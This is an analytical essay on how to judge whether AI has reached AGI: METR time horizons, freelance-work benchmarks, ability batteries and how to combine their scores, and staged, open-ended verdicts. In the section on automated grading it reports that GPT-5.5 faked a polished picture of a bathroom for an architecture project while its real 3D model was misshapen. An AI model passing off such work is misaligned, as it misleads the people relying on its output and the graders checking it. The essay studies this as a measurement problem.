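Here t is how long the task takes a person, P is the model's chance of completing it, and β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and models usually work several times faster than people.

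The horizon has doubled about every seven months, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

The test is now running out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported in January that the newest models failed relatively few of them. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. With so few failures, small choices in the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that correcting one error in the curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The test can still show that a model handles software tasks of roughly two working days, but not how much longer a task it could handle.

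A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do every task that takes a person two working days. Nearly all the tasks tested are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The tasks also need little background, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the work as a whole.

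The Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons from the freelance projects, but the method didn't work because models were no worse at projects that took people longer. Some coding and digital art that would take a person hours took models minutes, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. In programming, how long a job takes a person is a good guide to how hard it is for a model, but this apparently isn't true across the whole labour market.

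### Robots

Physical tasks used to be far beyond robots' abilities. *AI*, a Foresight Institute commentary from around 2010, doubted that any robot of the time could come close to passing the coffee test. It guessed that robots would take one decade to become usable and another to become skilful.

The coffee test is demanding because the robot must work in an unfamiliar house. On a production line, similar parts arrive in similar places all day, so a robot could work well there and still fail in a stranger's kitchen. A long household job also gives a robot many chances to fail. If making coffee took 20 steps and the robot had a 95% chance of completing each one, it would complete all of them only 36% of the time, unless it could detect and correct its mistakes.

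### Why are the puzzle scores so much higher?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's harness, but it met only 65% of Epoch's requirements. Part of this gap comes from the people the model was compared with.

| Test | Who sets the human standard | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Members of the public who had never seen the games | 100% | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GDPval | Professionals in the same occupation | 70.9% | GPT-5.2 |
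| Epoch's tasks | Epoch's own employees | 82% | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers who did the project for pay | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5 |

The percentages measure different things, but the second column matters for AGI. A typical well-educated adult with no relevant training would also fail most of the freelance projects, and nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Failing a professional-level work test therefore can't prove a system isn't an AGI, unless the definition requires it to outperform professionals, as OpenAI's does.

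An adult could, however, learn many of these jobs in a few months or years, which is why the training period in Ng's test is useful. A benchmark that only evaluates work done from a brief compares the model with someone who has already learned the job, but doesn't test whether the model could learn it too.

The kind of task probably explains much of the rest. A game reacts to every move and has a definite winning state. Fable 5.1 got no such feedback to show that its cluttered chart would confuse readers. Epoch found that models did best at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to use judgement or pick up a style from examples.

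The puzzle scores also would not have helped an employer choose between the two leading models. With their providers' harnesses, Astra was slightly ahead of Fable 5.2 on the games, and the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable was 17 points ahead at Epoch's actual work.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by a definition that requires matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this definition excludes most actual jobs, because computer work is only part of them. The work results fit the description "almost" AGI well, since Fable can do much of what professionals do, but an employer would still need someone to check its work.

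### Problems with using jobs as a test

GovAI's *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* concludes that every existing way of evaluating the automation of work has major limitations. The most obvious is the money and time required. Running Fable 5 on all 240 projects could cost $36,000 at the Center for AI Safety's limit of $150 per project, and people then have to inspect the results. METR needs one to two weeks for each model, even though software does most of its scoring. A Turing-AGI test with ten jobs would take weeks of judges' time and require ten skilled people for comparison.

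Using AI to grade the work would be cheaper, but it isn't accurate enough yet. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older AI models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and AI judges are bad at that for the same reason AI workers are. The automated judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress.

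Human graders disagree too. On GDPval, two experts agree only about 70% of the time. Suppose one piece of work is always truly better, and each expert independently recognises it with probability q. Then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.7$$

which gives q ≈ 82%. A model that was truly better on 20% of tasks would appear to win 31% of them, and one that was better on 90% would appear to win only 75%. On these assumptions, disagreement between graders makes weak models look better and strong ones look worse, and a pass mark has to allow for that.

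A model's result also depends on the time, tools and help it gets. The Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work like a demanding client. It found that the second agent improved the results. Models still aren't fully reliable at operating ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. A model might know how a ring should look but fail because it clicks in the wrong place. Whether that failure counts against its general intelligence is the same question as in the harness dispute.

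Permissions are a harder problem because they have nothing to do with ability. A machine might diagnose patients well but have no licence to prescribe. It can't take Goertzel's test if no university will enrol it, or Suleyman's unless someone opens a bank account for it. The share of jobs held by machines could therefore stay low long after machines became able to do them. So the employment test has to count the jobs machines could do, which brings back some of the guessing that a work test was supposed to avoid.

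Finally, jobs change once machines can do part of them. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations by hand. If machines took over 40 of an economy's 100 jobs and people moved into 40 new ones, machines would do 40% of the jobs on the old list but might do none on a new list, which would include only jobs that people are still paid to do. Nilsson's test would then show no progress. A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs in advance, as long as the list is recent enough that the work still matters.

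## Can a battery of separate abilities give the answer?

A battery is a set of tests that each target one ability. Its result is a cognitive profile, which gives a separate score for each ability instead of one total. Work tests can't provide separate scores because a job uses many abilities at once. For example, when Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart for Epoch AI, it may have misjudged how the chart looked, failed to imagine a reader's confusion, or not checked its work, but an employer couldn't tell which from the chart alone.

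A battery can show what a system is missing. Whether good scores across the battery would prove AGI depends on which abilities it tests, how it combines the scores, and whether tests designed for people measure the same things in machines.

### A map of human abilities

For more than a century, psychologists have given people different kinds of tests and recorded which scores correlate. If people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating digits backwards, the two tests probably draw on the same ability.

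Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges mental abilities in three levels. General intelligence is at the top, above broad abilities such as short-term memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning, which the ARC-AGI puzzles target. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as finding a rule from examples. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all major IQ tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

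### The AGI score

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues used this theory to score AI systems against their definition of AGI, which is AI that matches a well-educated adult. They adapted human tests to ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
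| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a short list, then reversing it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a conversation from the day before | 0% | 0% |
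| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 lost 43 points, 22 of them in the three memory domains. It got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One sample question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, although he never fought there. GPT-5 also lost seven points on speed. It could read, write and calculate quickly, but it was slow with images and sound.

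Ten of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4 come from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it couldn't process images or audio.

These scores are rough. The definition describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, which lets graders use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems by hand and sometimes reach different totals, so a difference of a few points between two graders means little.

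The 100% mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. Most graduates would presumably fall short, so a score somewhat below 100% is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. A zero for storing memories is much stronger evidence, because almost any adult can remember something from yesterday.

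Nobody has published comparable totals for 2026 models. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review of the evidence on GPT-6 Astra from September, found that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Astra would almost certainly beat GPT-5 on reasoning, where GPT-5 lost half the points for finding rules from examples and the only point for adapting to feedback. But Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result doesn't show how good its long-term memory is, because the games don't test that.

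### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a different battery in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight of the ten faculties it covers are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning, resisting impulses and switching strategy). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

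Testers would first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Developers shouldn't have access to these tasks beforehand, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system may do unusually well or badly at a format such as multiple choice for reasons unrelated to the faculty.

Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to represent adults with at least a secondary education. ARC Prize, by contrast, tested people in a single city for each benchmark.

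Finally, the testers would place the system within the range of human scores. If it beats 80% of the people sampled at memory tasks, it is at the 80th percentile for memory. Percentiles make the faculties easier to compare than raw scores do, because 70% correct might be excellent on one test and poor on another.

Being above the median in all ten faculties may sound like being an average person, but it is a far higher standard. If the faculties were unrelated in people, the share of people who met it would be

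$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1024}$$

Abilities are positively correlated in people, so the true share is larger. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten (assuming normally distributed scores). Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the median in even one faculty shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would have such weaknesses by that standard. A test of whether a machine is as general as a person should set a lower floor, one that nearly all adults in the sample reach in every faculty.

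### What the contest produced

The DeepMind paper profiles only three hypothetical systems. It describes existing tests as too weak to profile real ones, particularly for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore held a contest for new tests of these five faculties with Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The announcement of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* promised $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries per faculty and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

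One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In some, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its creators, describes how a small Claude model worked out that its farm would not be ready in time and called building it a critical mistake, but continued to build it. In the other games, which resemble Pokémon battles, the player must find out which creatures are strong against which. All five human testers found these battle games trivial, while some leading models struggled.

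Another entry asked models to plan staff shifts. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports that models averaged 81.5 out of 100 on small schedules but only 28.6 on large ones. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. The scoring is exact because software can calculate the best possible schedule. But the results compare the models with that schedule, not with people, and a person without software would probably also struggle to fill 3,360 slots.

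Metacognition is harder to score. A tester can ask a model how confident it is, but the number it gives may have no effect on what it does. The Turn Bench creator suggests having the model bet instead. For example, a model might gain one point for a right answer, lose three for a wrong one and get zero for declining to answer. If its chance of being right is q, answering gains it on average

$$q - 3(1-q) = 4q - 3$$

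points, so it should answer only if q is above 75%. A model that keeps answering questions it gets right half the time is overconfident, whatever confidence it reports.

Several other tests of self-knowledge appeared in spring 2026. In *Prajna-Bench* (2026), a contest entry, all seven models scored below 0.6 on a scale the entrant designed. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) presented five measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, but cautioned that they are not a validated scale of metacognition. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that online commenters accused another winner of submitting AI-generated work.

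These entries are useful starting points for single faculties, but nobody has yet combined them into a profile of a real model. Turn Bench's five human testers fall far short of the large, representative sample that DeepMind's second step requires. Google has continued to commission tests. In November 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a set of 544 prompts for testing models' reliability.

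### Ten scores or one?

Reducing a profile to one number for a yes-or-no answer can hide a missing ability. A system that scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth has an average of 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the missing ability were storing memories, such a system would have a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that averaging lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Other rules allow less of this. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, they all belong to one family:

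$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The lower p is, the more a weak score lowers the result. When p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. When p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score.

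| Ten scores | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5's domain scores | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average score suits someone who measures generality by how much of the human range of abilities a system has reached. The minimum score suits someone who thinks an AGI must match people at everything, but it ignores progress in every ability except the weakest, and one badly designed test can ruin the result.

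The geometric mean lies between them and suits the view that abilities depend on one another. Halving any one score lowers the geometric mean by the same proportion, whether that score falls from 100 to 50 or from 20 to 10. It is very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its average would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

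Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Fourati points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, about 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to this 24% than to its ordinary average. This is weak support, because there is no reason to expect the percentage of puzzles solved to equal a combined score for ten abilities. Fourati also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formulas working, and so lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% instead of 0. Using a number a hundred times smaller would have made that mean about 10%.

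The choice of rule affects claims about systems that haven't met Hendrycks and colleagues' standard for AGI, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway there. It doesn't affect which systems meet the standard, because all these rules give 100 when every score is 100.

### Who chooses the abilities?

The two batteries differ in how much importance they give to the same abilities. Theory of mind counts for 2% of the AGI score and planning for 1%, while DeepMind's framework makes social cognition one of its ten faculties and planning a major part of another. Speed counts for a tenth of the AGI score, but DeepMind's framework measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Faster chips could recover some of the seven points GPT-5 lost on speed in the AGI score without making it any better at reasoning or remembering.

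Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory doesn't settle these choices. *AI Evaluation* (2014) notes that the theory is one of several ways psychologists have arranged human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues also departed from it by leaving out six of its 16 broad abilities, which cover smell, touch, movement and specialised knowledge. They also split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, so it counts twice. GPT-5 would have scored 61% if they had counted it once.

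*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensorimotor ability half the weight, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that anyone who announces a verdict should disclose such choices. It also notes that the definition doesn't say whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it or has to use its abilities on its own initiative.

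This objection is a good reason to distrust small differences between total scores. It matters less for large gaps in a profile, since any list of abilities that includes memory would have revealed GPT-5's inability to form new memories.

### Training for the test

A published list of abilities also gives developers something to train for. A higher score is deserved if the training makes a model really able to remember last week's conversations, but not if it comes from contamination.

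Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording questions or using similar ones to tell the two apart. DeepMind's framework relies on secret tasks and outside auditors, but testing a commercial model can expose the tasks to its developer, as with ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, August 2026) describes a possible remedy that uses cryptographically secure environments to make tests of private models more trustworthy.

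### Borrowed abilities

Workarounds can hide a missing ability. Many models can take in a very long text, so a developer can give one the full record of its past conversations each time it starts. It will then appear to remember them, although it has stored nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and breaks down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that looks up facts online may seem to have a better memory for facts than it does.

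Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use and because the parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching rather than memory. They therefore propose deciding which tools to allow in each test and giving the human participants the same ones.

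That is fair as a comparison, but it can hide the gap the tester is looking for. A person and a machine might both do very well on a memory test if they could consult a complete transcript. Testers would do better to run such tests both with and without the tools, much as ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. A system that passes only with its transcript may still be general enough for many purposes, since people rely on diaries too, although they can recognise a colleague they met yesterday without one.

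### Do human tests fit machines?

The most fundamental objection is that a score may not mean the same thing for a machine as for a person. Repeating digits is a good test of working memory in people, but a computer program that can do nothing else can repeat a million digits. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory summarises patterns in human scores, which machines may not share.

Supporters of batteries can reply that machines need separate tests because their abilities are uneven. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities increase with the amount of computing used in training, so machine abilities aren't completely unrelated. But models trained with more computing could improve at everything without having abilities that divide up the way human ones do.

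Burnell and colleagues accept that some human abilities may not matter for machines and that machines have abilities people lack. Language models, for example, receive text directly and don't have to see or hear it. Under the framework, an AGI only has to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, which seems a sensible way to compare two different methods of reaching the same result.

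This works for tasks that matter in themselves, such as understanding a document, but not for artificial tasks like repeating digits, which matter only if scores on them predict something else. The Turn Bench creator points out that decades of research connect people's test scores with their success at work, but that there is little such evidence for language models. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to establish the connection. Researchers could do so by giving many models both a battery and a varied set of real jobs, then checking whether, for example, a low score for planning predicts failure at the jobs that need the most planning.

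## Should the judgement be staged and continuing instead of a single test?

Several researchers think no single test could decide whether AGI exists. They would gather different kinds of evidence in stages and keep looking for failures after a system has done well. Similarly, an examiner grants a driving licence after a single test, but a court can take it away if the driver later turns out to be dangerous.

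### The argument for keeping the verdict open

The case for staged judgement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence covers an open-ended range of tasks, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.
2. Any fixed test contains only a sample of those tasks.
3. Once developers know what a test contains, they can train for it, and a good score then reveals less about tasks outside the test.
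4. So a pass is evidence of general intelligence, but later evidence can outweigh it.

Morris and colleagues accept premise 1, writing that nobody could list every task a general system can do. Someone could reject it by defining AGI with a closed list of abilities. A system that passed everything on the list would then be an AGI by definition, even if it was helpless at something everyone had forgotten to include, and most people would probably rather change the list than accept that result.

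Premise 2 is less damaging than it sounds, because samples can be very informative. If a system passes all 1,000 tasks in a random sample, you can be 95% confident that it would fail at no more than about 0.3% of all the tasks. But nobody can list all the tasks, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. Test designers instead choose tasks that are easy to write and score, so the true failure rate could be much higher.

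Premise 3 applies less to secret tests, but the other two premises are enough to make a pass inconclusive. The argument doesn't show that a pass is weak evidence, and one well-designed test could still change a reasonable person's mind a great deal.

### How much each new test adds

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a certain system is generally intelligent. It then passes a test that 90% of general systems and 30% of non-general systems would pass. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, gives

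$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not general})}$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio, and here it is 0.9/0.3 = 3. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The pass raises the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | — | 0.25 | 20% |
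| One pass | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| One pass, then a pass on an independent test | 3 | 2.25 | 69% |
| One pass, then a pass on a test that largely repeats it | 1.2 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Two independent passes, then a failure on a third such test | 1/7 | 0.32 | 24% |

Passing a repeat of a test would have a likelihood ratio of 1.2 if, among systems that had passed the first time, 96% of the general ones and 80% of the others passed again. Passing ARC-AGI-2 after ARC-AGI-1 is probably closer to this than to passing an independent test, because the two share a format and developers can practise for both at once. A test of whether the system remembers last week's conversations would add much more evidence.

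Four independent passes would raise the probability from 20% to just over 95%. If every pass after the first had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, it would take 19 passes in total to exceed 95%, so a long list of passed benchmarks can be less convincing than a short one.

These numbers are invented, and realistic ones would be hard to get. People are the only systems that nearly everyone accepts as generally intelligent, so researchers can't measure how often generally intelligent machines pass. The result also depends on the initial estimate. Someone who was initially 5% confident that the system was an AGI would be 32% confident after two independent passes, while someone who began at 50% would be at 90%. They would still disagree about whether the system was probably an AGI, even though both had updated correctly.

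### Legg's two phases

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, would begin with a broad set of ordinary tasks. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He would test for it as follows:

1. Collect a large suite of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, and find out how well people typically do at each.
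2. Give the tasks to the system. If it falls short on any of them, it isn't an AGI.
3. If it passes, give a team of people a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They may look inside the system and use any method they like.
4. If they find one, the system fails. If they don't, it is an AGI for most practical purposes.

Legg had described much the same procedure before. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel asked him whether beating Minecraft or getting full marks on a well-known knowledge benchmark would convince him. Legg said no single thing would.

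The search in the third step makes up for some of the limits of a fixed suite. A random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of missing a weakness that affects one task in 1,000, but a team that suspects the weakness can test for it directly. In late 2025, Legg mentioned several such weaknesses. Models had trouble counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, or judging which of two cars was bigger when one was further away. They were also poor at learning a new skill over a long period, as people do in a new job.

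If a single failure is enough, "failing" a task has to mean doing worse than people typically do, averaged over many attempts, rather than making one mistake. A person with a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 1,000 tasks would get through all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts. Even with this definition, few people reach typical human performance at everything, and Legg says he wants a bar that doesn't exclude a lot of people. A lower minimum for each task would fit that aim better.

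The searchers will also need a referee. The searchers might report that a model can't tell whether a friend's joke is affectionate, and its developer might reply that many people can't either. Measuring how well people do on each proposed task would settle most of these disputes, but it would make the search slower and more expensive.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, including Legg, replace the single threshold with a grid, with levels of performance on one axis and narrow versus general systems on the other. Their examples of general systems date from 2023.

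| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | — | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through a website |
| 1: Emerging | At least equal to an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
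| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

Several rival definitions of AGI fit on the grid. Two researchers who argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI were describing Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's definition in terms of economically valuable work is closer to Exceptional AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI is the best match for most other definitions.

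The proposed way to place a system on the grid is a "living benchmark", with an agreed process for adding new tasks. Testers can show that a system hasn't reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. A system that passes the great majority of the tasks, including new ones that testers add, has reached the level for practical purposes, because any undiscovered failures would be too unusual to matter.

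Morris and colleagues don't fix the share of tasks a system has to pass, and the verdict can depend on it. Suppose a system is Expert at 60% of tasks, Competent at another 30% and Emerging at the last 10%. If it has to reach a level on more than half of the tasks, it is an Expert AGI. With a threshold of 80% it is a Competent AGI, and with 95% only an Emerging one. Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

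The grid's other axis, generality, is cruder, with only two columns, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised Morris and colleagues for this two-way split and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. That seems like an improvement, because a model that can do all office work but can't learn a new job doesn't fit well in either column. DeepMind's later framework of ten faculties would give such a model a low score for learning.

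### The Nature cascade

In February 2026, four researchers at UC San Diego argued that AGI had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, compare machines with individual people, who don't have to be perfect or know every field to count as intelligent. They believe that no bright line separates systems with general intelligence from those without it, so they look at increasingly demanding evidence. Johnson, writing for the university, describes three tiers:

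- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues conclude that leading language models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because hardly any people reach it. They also point out that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence, usually just by talking to them and watching them solve problems.

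The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to this comparison in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He notes that a glance is normally enough to judge whether fruit in a grocery store is real, but if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing fakes, you would be right to look more closely. He argues that the fact that engineers built language models to produce humanlike answers is likewise relevant evidence, and that considering it isn't bias against machines.

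Maudlin is right that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine than in a person. A non-general machine is more likely to pass a law exam than a person with no general ability, so the likelihood ratio is lower for the machine. This only means that a machine needs more varied and harder tests. It doesn't support Maudlin's conclusion that behaviour can never be enough.

Other comments on the same page question the definition. Daniel Story notes that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks humans can do, but then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to require a body. Will Conner thinks general intelligence plausibly requires a system to form new goals of its own. Chen and colleagues argue that an oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent, but Conner finds this argument far too quick. Morris and colleagues would agree with Chen and colleagues. They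 grade autonomy on a separate scale, since people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool.

*Turing cycles* criticizes Chen and colleagues for switching from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use for something closer to superintelligence. A reader who is told that AGI is here may imagine much more than Chen and colleagues' evidence supports.

#### Does the new mathematics reach the top tier?

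Chen and colleagues left the superhuman tier open when they published their argument. AI has since produced remarkable mathematics. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks, by July. Faisal mentions two later results: OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

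Very few people do anything comparable, so it is hard to deny that AI has reached the superhuman tier in mathematics, at least when working with a mathematician. These results also weaken the objection that language models only recombine what they have read and must fail on new problems, because nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy.

It is less clear whether the proofs count as "revolutionary". Faisal reports that ARC Prize takes them as evidence that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. A scientific revolution often begins with a new question, but Bernhard Riemann had already posed this one. The tier also refers to science, which usually involves experiments and uncertain data as well as proofs.

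The results are more of a problem for the idea of a cascade. In people, an achievement in the top tier is nearly always good evidence of the ordinary abilities below it, but Sol's trouble with ARC-AGI-3's games showed that this isn't true of machines. Adding tiers at the top helps measure a system's most advanced abilities, but the disagreement about AGI is mostly about gaps in more basic ones.

### Running out of easy tasks

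Chollet keeps looking for tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. By his criterion, AGI has arrived only when nobody can come up with any.

Chollet's search is similar to the one in Legg's procedure but has no deadline. Legg would stop after a month or two, whereas Chollet's search has been going since 2019. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that the foundation was already working on a fourth version of its benchmark and planned a fifth. The foundation hoped to release a version each year if AI progress warranted it.

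ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal writes that it will target the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In September, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation" and recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI).

These subjects don't fit well with Chollet's criterion. Hardly anyone can improve an AI model, so a machine that failed to do it would not be failing at something easy for people. Invention fits better if the tasks are modest. Most people can make up a game for a bored child or find a new use for a broken umbrella. But if the tasks require prize-winning invention, a low score will show that machines aren't geniuses, and they could still be generally intelligent. Testing the tasks on members of the public, as ARC Prize has done before, would show whether most people can do them.

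### Can an open verdict ever close?

A staged judgement could continue indefinitely, because someone can always think of another test, and people whose contracts depend on AGI will need a date. Testers can avoid this by deciding in advance when to stop, then announcing a verdict that later evidence may reverse, just as a driving licence can be revoked after the driver has passed the test.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed such a rule in 2022. He listed five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* notes that a single system would have to succeed at three or more of them. Nobody can quietly raise this standard, but as with any fixed test, a developer could train a system for three of the published tasks.

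*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also sets numerical thresholds. To reach its "Baby AGI" level, a system must, among other conditions, gain capability per unit of resources at or above a set rate in several domains. Evaluators must publish that rate before the audit period begins. They may tighten thresholds over time, which seems fair as long as the new thresholds apply only to later audits.

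Legg's time limit may be the best compromise, because it fixes the amount of searching without revealing the tasks. The sponsors could decide beforehand how many teams will search and for how long, and how many people must find a task easy before a system's failure at it counts.

#### Moving the goalposts

An open process also lets sceptics raise the standard each time a machine meets it. ARC Prize had planned the next two versions of its test well before Astra's success, though a reader of Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* might suspect the foundation of raising the standard in response.

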